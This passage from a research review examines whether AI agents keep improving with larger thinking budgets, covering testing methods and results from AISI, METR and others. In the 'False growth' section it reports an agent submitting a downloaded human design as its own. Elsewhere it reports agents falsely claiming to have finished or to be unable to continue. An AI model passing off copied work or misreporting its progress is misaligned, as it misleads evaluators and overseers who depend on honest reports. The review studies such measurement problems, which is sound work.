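With a cap of 16, the S-curve above gives (58.5 − 49.8) / 0.30, or about 29 points per tenfold increase, and the line gives 33. Both pass easily. The S-curve keeps passing at every doubling up to 4,096 and first fails at 8,192, when it scores 79.7 and has almost nothing left to gain. So a pass shows only that the system has not levelled off yet. A failure shows that growth is slow, not that it has stopped. A system that gained 0.9 points per tenfold increase forever would fail despite having no ceiling.

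The result can also depend on very few runs. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If only one of a model's 60 runs first succeeds in the second half of its budget, g is 5.5. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one late success gives a g of 0.7 and two give 1.3, so one run in 500 can change the conclusion.

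### Whether the next step up brings a real gain

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, use a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold. They run an agent on the same n tasks at several budgets. For each step from one budget to the next, they compute the change in success on every task, and then the average change, d. To estimate the standard error of d, they draw new samples from the list of changes thousands of times, a method called the bootstrap. If s is that standard error and the full benchmark has N tasks, then

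C = d − 1.645 · s · √((N − n)/(N − 1))

is a lower bound that the true gain should exceed about 95% of the time. The square root corrects for having sampled a sizeable part of a finite benchmark. A step brings a statistically significant gain if C is above zero, and the plateau starts at the end of the last step that does.

Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, a larger budget solves 20 that the smaller one missed but fails on 8 that the smaller one solved. The average gain is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Leaving out the square root, C is about 1.7 points, so the gain is significant. But testing five steps gives five chances of a false alarm. Li and colleagues' correction raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.326, and C then falls just below zero.

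Their worked example tests a Qwen model on 189 web-search tasks, with context budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first three steps brought significant gains. On the fourth, C was −4.5 points, so they place the plateau at 112,000 tokens. However, each step adds the same number of tokens, so it is a smaller proportional increase than the one before. A curve that rose ten points per doubling forever would gain 3.2 points on the first step and only 1.9 on the last, and a gain of 1.9 points could easily go undetected in a sample of 189 tasks. Doubling the budget at each step avoids this problem.

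Passing this test shows that the extra budget helped over that step. A failure could mean that the gain was zero, the sample was too small, or the step was too short. Li and colleagues also made the agent keep working until it had used its whole budget, and found that it sometimes lost correct answers it had reached with a smaller budget. A fall in the curve may then mean that the agent can't tell when to stop. It doesn't mean that the agent's reach has shrunk, since reach is defined so that a system may leave budget unspent.

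### A ladder of harder tasks

Both of those tests use a fixed set of tasks, so the score must flatten once the system has solved them all. A ladder of tasks avoids this if testers keep adding harder rungs. At each rung, they find the smallest budget that gives a 50% success rate, then measure how much that budget grows from one rung to the next. The table shows this for the three earlier curves, which all give a cost of $1 at one hour and $8 at two hours.

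| Next rung | Levelling off | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h to 1.25 h | × 1.54 | × 1.68 | × 1.95 |
| 1.25 h to 1.5 h | × 1.56 | × 1.68 | × 1.73 |
| 1.5 h to 1.75 h | × 1.67 | × 1.68 | × 1.59 |
| 1.75 h to 2 h | × 2.00 | × 1.68 | × 1.49 |
| 2 h to 2.25 h | × 4.50 | × 1.68 | × 1.42 |
| 2.25 h to 2.5 h | out of reach | × 1.68 | × 1.37 |

A steady or falling multiplier is some evidence that performance can keep rising, and a multiplier that rises from rung to rung is some evidence that it can't. Neither is conclusive. A system that runs out of memory at a certain size of task can improve steadily until it reaches that size and then stop improving. A system with a rising multiplier may still reach every rung if it can think for an enormously long time.

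Luck matters more on the hardest tasks, where successes are rare. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. A task that the model solves 5% of the time would meet this standard about 2% of the time, compared with 23% if one success were enough.

The longest tasks are also expensive to prepare, because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. A program can cheaply generate puzzles of any size, but a system might solve larger ones just by carrying out one known procedure for longer.

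### One long run against several short ones

Performance can keep improving as runs get longer even if the system never builds on its earlier work, because a longer run has more chances to get lucky. Suppose that a one-hour run has a 10% chance of solving a problem. At least one of ten separate one-hour runs will then solve it about 65% of the time, and a ten-hour run will do equally well if each of its hours has the same independent chance of success. If the ten-hour run does better than that, its earlier hours are helping its later ones, and if it does worse, they are hindering them.

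*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on tasks such as speeding up the software that trains and serves AI models. It compared one run of 12 or 24 hours with the best of two or four shorter runs totaling the same hours. The best of four short runs slightly beat the long run on small, self-contained pieces of code, but got only 77% of the long run's score on complete systems. This suggests that agents working on complete systems build on earlier work, although the evidence covers only two such tasks and two models.

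The long run has to improve by more than the short runs gain from keeping the best of several attempts. In one case from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. By the paper's calculation, it would have had to rise by about 3.4 points to match using the same hours for more attempts.

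A long run may also win only because the short runs were too short to finish. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. The ten runs overtook the single run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. The comparison therefore needs repeating at several totals. If the long run's lead keeps growing with the total, the system is probably accumulating something useful. If the lead shrinks, the extra length may only have let the long run finish. McFadyen and colleagues also counted the ten runs as a success if any one of them was right, which overstates how well short runs perform when nobody can tell which answer is right.

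A single run can also be compared with luck. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) measures the new-best rate, the share of attempts that beat every earlier attempt in the same run. If attempts were independent, the nth would be the best so far with probability 1/n. Over 100 attempts, that gives a new-best rate of 29% in the first ten and 2.5% in the other ninety. A late rate far above 2.5% would mean the agent is building on its earlier attempts. The early rate is much less informative. In the paper's experiments, it was 35% to 36% under all three ways of managing the agent's context.

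The size of the gains also matters, because an agent can repeatedly beat its own best score with trivial changes. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 135 of 150 runs improved in the second half of their time, but the median gain was only about 3%.

### A fresh start from where the last run stopped

When a run stops improving, the model may have reached its limit, or the record of its earlier attempts may be holding it back. Starting a fresh run of the same model from the best solution so far can help distinguish these two causes.

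Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tested this on a programming contest problem scored by solution quality. They took an agent that had stalled after 30 proposals and gave it another 30, either in the same session or in a new one that began with only the best solution. Continuing the session raised the best score by 1.6% and cost $6.66, while starting again raised it by 4.5% and cost $3.44. They ran each condition only three times, and the gain from starting again varied widely (standard deviation 2.1 points).

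If the fresh run improves and the continued run doesn't, the model was capable of more than it achieved in the continued run. If neither improves, the model may be at its limit, or the solution may be close to the best possible. Giving the same solution to a stronger model or a skilled person would help distinguish these cases, since any improvement they found would show that a better solution existed.

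One successful restart doesn't show that restarts will always work. Tan and colleagues restarted a team of four agents three times on the same problem, and its average best score rose by 11.2%, then 4.8%, then 1.7%. If the gains kept shrinking at about that rate, all later restarts together would add about 1%. Tan and colleagues think the gains shrank because most of their tasks have a limit on how good a solution can be. Testing whether restarts also let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't would require a series of increasingly hard tasks.

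### The last answer or the best one

McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success from the moment it first submits a right answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. A performance curve drawn this way can never fall, and it can keep rising when the system has stopped getting better.

The revision process from earlier, which corrects 20% of wrong answers in each round and spoils 5% of right ones, shows how large the difference can be. If it starts at 40% accuracy, 80% of its final answers are right after 20 rounds, and that is its ceiling. But by then 99% of its runs have given the right answer at some point, and that share keeps rising towards 100%, so someone who scored the best answer instead of the last would find no ceiling below 100%.

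When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last answer in runs where the model got no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes the same pattern in a small web-scraping task. The agent would write a working script, notice a minor formatting problem, and break the script while trying to fix the formatting.

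When a reliable check exists, the best answer the system produces is the right one to score, because the system can keep the answer that passed. Otherwise, the right one to score is the answer users get, which is either the last one or the one the system selects. If the gap between these two scores widens as the thinking budget grows, the system is producing right answers but not returning them.

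### False plateaus

A flat curve may result from how the experiment was run. Limits on turns or time can end a run long before it has used its tokens, and a scaffold that handles context badly can lose results that later steps need. McFadyen and colleagues warn about these problems, but they also ended a run whenever a model gave three or more equivalent answers in a row, to reduce unproductive loops. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of the unsolved runs ended this way. These results therefore show little about what the models would have done with their full nominal budgets of 10 or 30 million tokens. The models might not have found new answers with more tokens, but testers should report how many runs were still active at each budget.

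Agents also stop too early on their own. Hu and colleagues' software prompted agents to continue whenever they tried to finish before time was up. In three runs that the researchers selected as examples, the agents then improved their scores by 7%, 14% and 25%. In another run, a model compared 20 versions of a program without detecting that every trial ran the same stored copy, so its changes could not have affected the measurements.

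Even a long flat stretch can be temporary. Of Hu and colleagues' 150 runs, 51 set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the run without one. One run's best score stayed at 6.05 for nearly seven hours and then rose to 8.58. An experimenter who stopped each run after, for example, three hours without progress would have mistaken that flat stretch for a plateau.

### False growth

Measurement noise can produce a rising curve even when nothing is improving. Suppose a system repeatedly submits equally good solutions, and each measurement has a random error of two points. The best score so far will be about 3 points too high after ten submissions and 6.5 points too high after a thousand. Measuring the winning solution again and using only the new score removes this upward bias.

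More time also gives an agent more chances to find an existing answer. Hu and colleagues asked one agent to design a method for compressing a video model's memory. It downloaded key parts of an existing human design and submitted them as its own, but another model reviewed and rejected the submission. Without that review, the score would have gone up with no improvement in the agent's reasoning.

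Feedback can leak answers as well. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and, in some runs, told the model whether each one was right. With four options per question, a system could guess the answer in at most four tries, so they removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The same problem can arise on any task with few plausible answers.

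### What a finite test can establish

If a system solves 60 out of 100 ten-hour tasks with a given budget, its true success rate on such tasks is probably above 50%, so any ceiling on its reach must be at least ten hours. Harder tasks and larger budgets can raise this lower bound, but no finite series of tests can show that there is no ceiling. If the system fails on hundred-hour tasks with every budget tried, that doesn't prove there is a ceiling either, since it might succeed with a larger budget.

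The result also applies to only one model with one scaffold. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting each new model on the tasks that earlier agents could not do.

Evidence about how a system improves can give a reason to extrapolate. Testers could measure whether, as tasks get harder, the checker's false-positive rate falls as fast as the chance of a right answer. They could also delete a system's notes halfway through a run to see whether its later progress depends on them. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a test of whether such notes carry over to new problems. A model with fixed weights revises its own tools and notes as it plays games, and at each stage a fresh copy uses them on games not used in the revisions. If each round of revisions helped on new problems and made the next round take less compute, that would be a reason to expect growth to continue past the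 largest budget tested.

Examining how a system works can also help explain why its performance plateaus. In Tan and colleagues' study, the agents' proposed edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart, and their reasoning fell from about 28,000 tokens per proposal to 7,000. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation that a long history makes agents cautious, though an agent running out of good ideas might behave the same way.

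For very simple systems, knowing the mechanism can be enough to tell whether performance has a ceiling. The proof-lister's design guarantees that it has none, even though it would fail a little way up the ladder in any test we could practically run. A deterministic machine with fixed memory must eventually repeat itself, so it has a ceiling even if it passes every such test. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model working with tools and notes, so evidence about its mechanism can only make continued growth seem more or less likely.

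## What happens when current models get far more time?

Extra time helps current models a great deal on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others. The broadest evidence comes from the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues, who let each run use between 5 million and 100 million tokens. In most cases, this was far more than evaluations usually allow.

### How AISI gave models more time

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each attempted FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, where models complete tasks by typing computer commands. AISI added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, where the goal is to find a hidden string by breaking into a program or cracking a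 code. In the other, five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The newest model in these two tests was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

Besides raising the token limits, AISI made two changes that let runs continue. Whenever a run's context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote. The model could also submit another answer after each one, and it received a standard prompt to refine its approach or try a different one. In the main experiment, each model made ten runs per task. In five, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, or on how many points it had earned on HealthBench. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer.

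The token counts include what a model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads its context at every turn, so later turns use more tokens than early ones. AISI estimated that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns about 16 million, so five times as many turns use about 34 times as many tokens. A curve that flattens as tokens increase may flatten much less when plotted against the number of turns, at least until summaries stop the context from growing.

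### Where more tokens helped

The table shows the models' average gain when AISI raised the budget from the largest typically used in published evaluations to AISI's own cap. The fifth column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. A model counts as still improving if it passes AISI's slope test, described earlier.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Still improving at the cap |
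|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | one of six without feedback, two with it |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | some, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |
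| Capture-the-flag | – | 50 million | – | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | three of five |

AISI raised the budgets for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by less than a factor of two, so their small average gains are weak evidence of a plateau. Terminal-Bench scores improved almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores. That rate is rough, because it comes from a budget increase of only 37%, but it fits with all six models still improving at the cap. The clearest plateau is on HealthBench, where scores rose by a third of a point when AISI gave models about 600 times the usual budget.

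The FrontierMath result calls for caution because it comes from 12 problems, and the gains varied so much between models that AISI reports them as 11.7 points plus or minus 11. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Performance can level off for very different reasons. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving before the cap. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, probably lacked the skill to get much further into the attack. Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps, so it had little room to improve.

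McFadyen and colleagues suggest that on HealthBench the models may have lacked medical knowledge, the grading may have been too coarse to register better answers, or the researchers' software may have been poorly suited to the task. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so they couldn't look anything up. But they also had none on Humanity's Last Exam, where longer runs did help, so a lack of tools can't be the whole explanation.

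### What the gains depended on

AISI's curves cannot fall, because they count the best answer so far. Most results were lower when AISI scored only the first or last answer. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the answers could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks. If that holds more widely, models could keep many of the right answers they now abandon, even without an outside check.

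Feedback accounted for much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam. Extra tokens added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they didn't. The larger figure is therefore a poor guide to performance on questions whose answers nobody knows. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference to the gain from extra tokens (11.9 points against 11.4), perhaps because models could run code there to test their ideas.

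A language model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and with this many submissions a lenient grader could have produced gains by accident. AISI had two stronger models regrade a sample. They almost always agreed, and by their grading, the original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. It had also rejected 12% of the right ones, so if anything the published scores are slightly too low.

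Most models soon stopped producing new answers. 90% of the improvement from resubmitting came within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, four on SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. Terminal-Bench was the only one of the five main benchmarks where a large share of runs used their whole budget. About a third of the runs without feedback did so. On the other benchmarks, AISI's rule against repeated answers ended most unsolved runs early.

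### What newer models do with the time

Newer models generally scored higher at the cap, except on HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. On the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they began solving tasks. An evaluation with a small fixed token budget can therefore miss a growing part of what new models can do.

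A newer model might score higher because it solves tasks that older ones couldn't, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes more tasks in time. AISI found that the first two explained most of the improvement. Using a regression, it estimated that the share of tasks within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag exercises and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro between the oldest model and the newest. Token savings were less consistent. On the capture-the-flag exercises, the newest model used roughly a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on tasks within its reach, or about 40% as many on tasks that every model could do. AISI found no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

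Each new generation of models also tends to gain less from splitting a budget between separate runs. Averaged over all six models, ten short runs beat one long run with the same total budget on every main benchmark, if one right answer among the ten counts as a success. The advantage was 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of 1 million.

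This is some evidence that the newest models build on their earlier work during a long run. But a million tokens may be too few to finish a hard problem, and with only 12 problems, a few lucky runs could change the ranking. Repeating the comparison with larger token totals would help settle this.

Developers improved models' ability to use more time by training new models. In a takeoff driven by thinking alone, a model would be limited to the ability it started with. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving within 10 million tokens, at least with AISI's software, while a model released less than a year later was usually still improving at that point. Training therefore affects how much a model gains from thinking longer, and the curve for one generation is a poor guide to where the next will level off.

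### Agents that do worse as their context fills

Li and colleagues found much less benefit from longer runs. Their benchmark combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and using tools such as customer-service software. Agents had to choose from a shared pool of tools for every kind of task, whereas they usually receive only the relevant ones. This alone lowered most agents' scores, with GPT-5's average falling from 60.9 to 47.1. A few models did better on search because they found tools intended for other tasks that worked better than an ordinary web search.

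The researchers then tested five models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next) at several context budgets. For each budget, the agent started the task over and had to keep working until the budget ran out. Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse. Some fluctuated or declined from the start, depending on the model and the kind of task.

When Li and colleagues followed ten randomly chosen tasks across budgets, they saw agents switch between right and wrong answers as the budget grew. They attribute this to long histories, which can interfere with correct reasoning, and to chance, since a fresh run may take a different route. Chance could explain many of the smaller declines, because a score of 40% on 75 reasoning tasks has a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

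Li and colleagues also tried two ways of helping agents cope with long histories, using Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding and tool-use tasks. The agent either summarised its progress before each turn or revised its work after a review by GPT-5. GPT-5's reviews raised scores, most of all in coding, but with both methods performance still levelled off or fell at larger budgets. They conclude that the plateau reflects "an inherent limitation of sequential scaling".

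That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. It rests on two models and two kinds of task, and the paper leaves out methods that keep the context short by compressing it. The budgets were also small. The descriptions of the shared tools take up nearly 64,000 tokens, so an agent with the largest reported search budget of 128,000 tokens had only about half left for the task. AISI's software wrote its first summary at about that length, and all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag exercises at 50 million total tokens.

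The two studies also measure different things. AISI credits a run if any of its answers is right, while Li and colleagues push agents to continue after they try to stop, then score the final answer. An agent that finds the right answer and then abandons it would improve by AISI's measure and get worse by theirs. Their study is therefore better evidence of what a user would get from an agent that can't judge when to stop, and AISI's is better evidence of what a model can find when something else checks its answers.

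Running agents in parallel had a similar problem. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by about half. But the agents often failed to identify the correct attempt, and their choices sometimes got worse with more attempts. GPT-5 as an outside judge generally did worse than models judging their own work. Li and colleagues suspect this is because models find their own reasoning easier to follow. However, they measure self-judgement only by the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts. A model that approved everything it wrote would get a perfect score, so part of the apparent advantage may be leniency.

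Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy even when the model has no long history of tool use. *Does Thinking More always Help?*, discussed earlier, found this in small reasoning models. McFadyen and colleagues cite two other 2025 papers, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance. Such declines don't necessarily mean that the range of problems a model is able to solve has shrunk, but they do mean that a larger budget helps little when the model judges its own answers poorly and the task has no reliable check.

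### How steep the usual curve is

Toby Ord points out that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often raises a model's benchmark score from about 20% to about 80%. He found this pattern for o1 on AIME, for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Some models level off below 80%, and some improve more slowly.

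He also argues that the first reasoning models improved mostly because they could use longer chains of thought. In one of his examples, training raised the score somewhat at a fixed length, but raised it much more by letting the model make good use of about thirty times as many tokens. This supports the idea that thinking time matters a great deal, though here too the model needed training before it could use the time.

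Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) is pessimistic about such curves. When a method needs exponentially more compute, computer scientists usually take it as a sign that the method can't solve the problem at scale, because methods that try every possibility behave the same way. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step, but the next step still needs many times more than the last. The essay acknowledges that the practical value of better answers may grow much faster than the scores.

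Ord's pattern looks better when measured in task length instead of scores. Suppose the rise from 20% to 80% is the middle of a symmetrical S-curve. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the odds of success by four, which raises the success rate from 20% to 50% and then to 80%. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length would succeed 80% of the time with ten times the compute. On METR's tasks, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time (the 80% length) is four to six times shorter than the 50% length. If Ord's pattern held there, ten times the compute would make the 80% length four to six times longer.

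That would be a power law, and AISI's cyber result from the first section is close to it, with the 80% length increasing about fourfold for every tenfold increase in tokens. Redwood Research guesses considerably slower growth, with ten times the budget only about doubling the length. But the AISI result comes from one model at two budgets, and Ord's examples are contest mathematics and puzzles.

Fogelson and colleagues, however, report "sharply diminishing returns" to inference compute on METR's time horizon, citing work by Ord. The time horizon has no maximum, so the scale can't explain the diminishing returns. This is more direct evidence about METR's tasks than a calculation from contest mathematics. But it concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and AISI's results suggest that later models make better use of large budgets.

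The other example is the flattening of Elo ratings in board games, mentioned earlier. But the cited work rates players relative to perfect play, which no player can surpass. A player close to perfect has almost nothing to gain from more search, so the plateau may come from the games rather than from a limit on search. Mathematics and engineering have no known equivalent of perfect play.

They also describe a formula that often fits the success rate when a model makes repeated attempts and a reliable check can identify a correct one. The logarithm of the success rate is roughly a·k^b, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are both negative. If a = −3 and b = −0.3, for example, the success rate is 5% with one attempt, 22% with ten, 47% with a hundred, 69% with a thousand and 83% with ten thousand.

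According to a footnote in the same paper, such curves can flatten slowly because benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. If every question were equally hard, the share left unsolved would shrink exponentially with more attempts. In a mixed benchmark, the easy questions tend to be solved first, leaving increasingly hard ones for later attempts. Part of the slope therefore depends on the mix of questions the benchmark's designers chose. This may help explain why AISI's curves are much shallower than Ord's. His pattern amounts to 30 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 12 on FrontierMath and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also started from already large budgets, so it may have measured a flatter part of the curve.

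### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike most benchmarks, whose questions have already been answered, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. They come from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of the first open problems that AI systems solved came from the same collection, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, which rejects invalid proofs.

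Epoch AI (2026) gave five AI systems one attempt at each problem, with up to 72 hours of working time and a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems (3%).

This result covers only one time budget, so it can't show whether more time would have helped. At least some of the other problems were solvable, since Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't separate the effect of larger budgets from that of other models or human mathematicians.

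Running the same system with larger budgets would distinguish them. If the odds of success quadrupled with each tenfold increase, as in Ord's examples, GPT-6 Astra's 3% would become about 11% at $3,000 per problem and 33% at $30,000. Running the full set at $30,000 per problem could cost about $2 million. Open problems probably differ in difficulty far more than contest questions do, so the odds would likely rise more slowly than in this example.

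## How do models compare with people as budgets grow?

When researchers give AI agents and people the same task, the agents usually do better on small budgets, but people overtake them as the budget grows. If that pattern held at every level of difficulty, agents would fail the test of comparable cost even if their performance never stopped rising.

### Early comparisons

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is a set of seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the result doesn't show how well one person would do with 32 hours on a single attempt.

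In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. They also recruited eight people who had or were working towards PhDs in the field. On three papers, the people scored 41.4% after 48 hours and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. On a set of four papers, o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and the people passed it after about 24 hours.

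The human score is the best of three attempts at each paper, and the people could use AI assistants, so the comparison favours them in some ways. It also treats an hour of o1's time as equal to an hour of a person's, although o1 was much cheaper. A 12-hour run cost about $400 in model fees, while 48 hours of human work would cost $7,200 at $150 an hour.

Part of the problem was that most models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or couldn't continue. Starace and colleagues therefore tried a version of the software that kept the agent working and prompted it to go one step at a time. This raised o1's average over all 20 papers from 13.2% to 24.4% with 12 hours. Tripling the time to 36 hours raised it only to 26.0%, so early stopping doesn't explain the plateau. The new version lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, which suggests that results like these depend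 heavily on the prompts.

### Many attempts where one levels off

Joel Becker and a colleague at METR later argued, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, that benchmarks often stop agents too soon. They had expected the agents' scores on RE-Bench to rise more slowly as the number of attempts grew, because the models of the time seemed so limited. The curve appeared to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but when more data came in, it kept rising.

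Becker concedes in a footnote that a single attempt usually levels off over time. But he argues that software could run many short attempts one after another and keep the best, since agents on RE-Bench can usually see their scores as they work. This is a good reply for tasks with a reliable score. On PaperBench, however, the agent can't see the grading criteria, so the software would have no sure way to choose which attempt to keep.

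Even with a perfect score for comparing attempts, the gains from keeping the best one grow at most logarithmically with the number of attempts if the scores are thin-tailed. Agents that work this way would still fall behind people whose progress is closer to proportional to their effort. Becker's observation is evidence against an early ceiling on RE-Bench, but people could still be far ahead at large budgets.

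Becker also points out that agents do little work in many comparisons. The designer of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, estimates that each would take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, but agents spend at most a few dollars per run. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a language model for a particular test, but several models stop after two to four. Becker expects that by April 2026 models could have made good use of much larger budgets on PaperBench than o1 could. He adds that METR doesn't know where the limits are.

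### The budget at which people catch up

In July 2026, METR proposed using the expenditure horizon to compare agents with people on optimisation problems. The horizon is the budget above zero at which an agent and people make the same amount of improvement. METR explains in a related note (2026) that a plain score is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure like the expenditure horizon is needed when returns to spending are high.

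METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, then scaled up the estimates because they tended to be lower than the hours contributors reported. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The cost of each 1% stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This surprised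 METR, which had expected improvements to become more expensive as the easy ones ran out.

METR then ran six models, each starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise and disappeared when METR measured the final programs again. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real improvements of about 1.5% and 1%.

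METR also calculated these two models' horizons under different assumptions about the cost of human progress. The horizon is the budget at which the agent and humans achieve the same improvement, so dividing it by the human cost of a 1% speed-up gives the agent's percentage speed-up at that budget.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up there |
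|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs, but the speed-ups roughly show the shape of each agent's curve. GPT-5.5 gained 0.76 points as its spending rose from $160 to $2,300. It gained only about 0.02 more by $9,400, compared with the 0.4 it would have gained at the same rate per tenfold increase in spending. By METR's estimate, people would have achieved a further 2.8% with that extra $7,100. Opus 4.8's curve also flattened, although its last figure is beyond the $10,000 limit and so seems partly extrapolated.

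These are single runs, and Hu and colleagues found that agents sometimes improve again after long flat stretches. The speed-ups may also overstate what the agents contributed. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which the model had found by measuring where time was spent.

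### How much the NanoGPT trial can establish

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the model's thinking for the rest. If Opus 4.8 followed the same pattern, only about $330 to $990 of its $3,300 paid for the model's own tokens. METR thinks the agents used experiments wastefully because they had continuous access to 32 GPUs. It expects a more efficient setup to lower the cost of each improvement without greatly raising the largest speed-up the agents could find.

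The human estimate also leaves out some time and money. Contributors drew on published research and on conversations with one another, and METR didn't count most of the time spent on these. It also didn't count their spending on GPUs, which was modest, at about $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two people it interviewed.

An agent's starting point also affects its result. METR started its agents from a record that already included at least one improvement made by AI, which probably left less for them to find. In earlier runs from a 2024 record, models seemed to remember improvements that people had made later, so METR left those runs out. A developer could also have trained its model on this contest. METR (2026) adds that what works on a model with 124 million parameters may not matter much for one with more than 100 billion.

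The trial measured agents working alone, although people usually work with AI. METR expects people who use agents well to do better than people or agents alone, but it cites earlier work in which people did worse with AI help than without.

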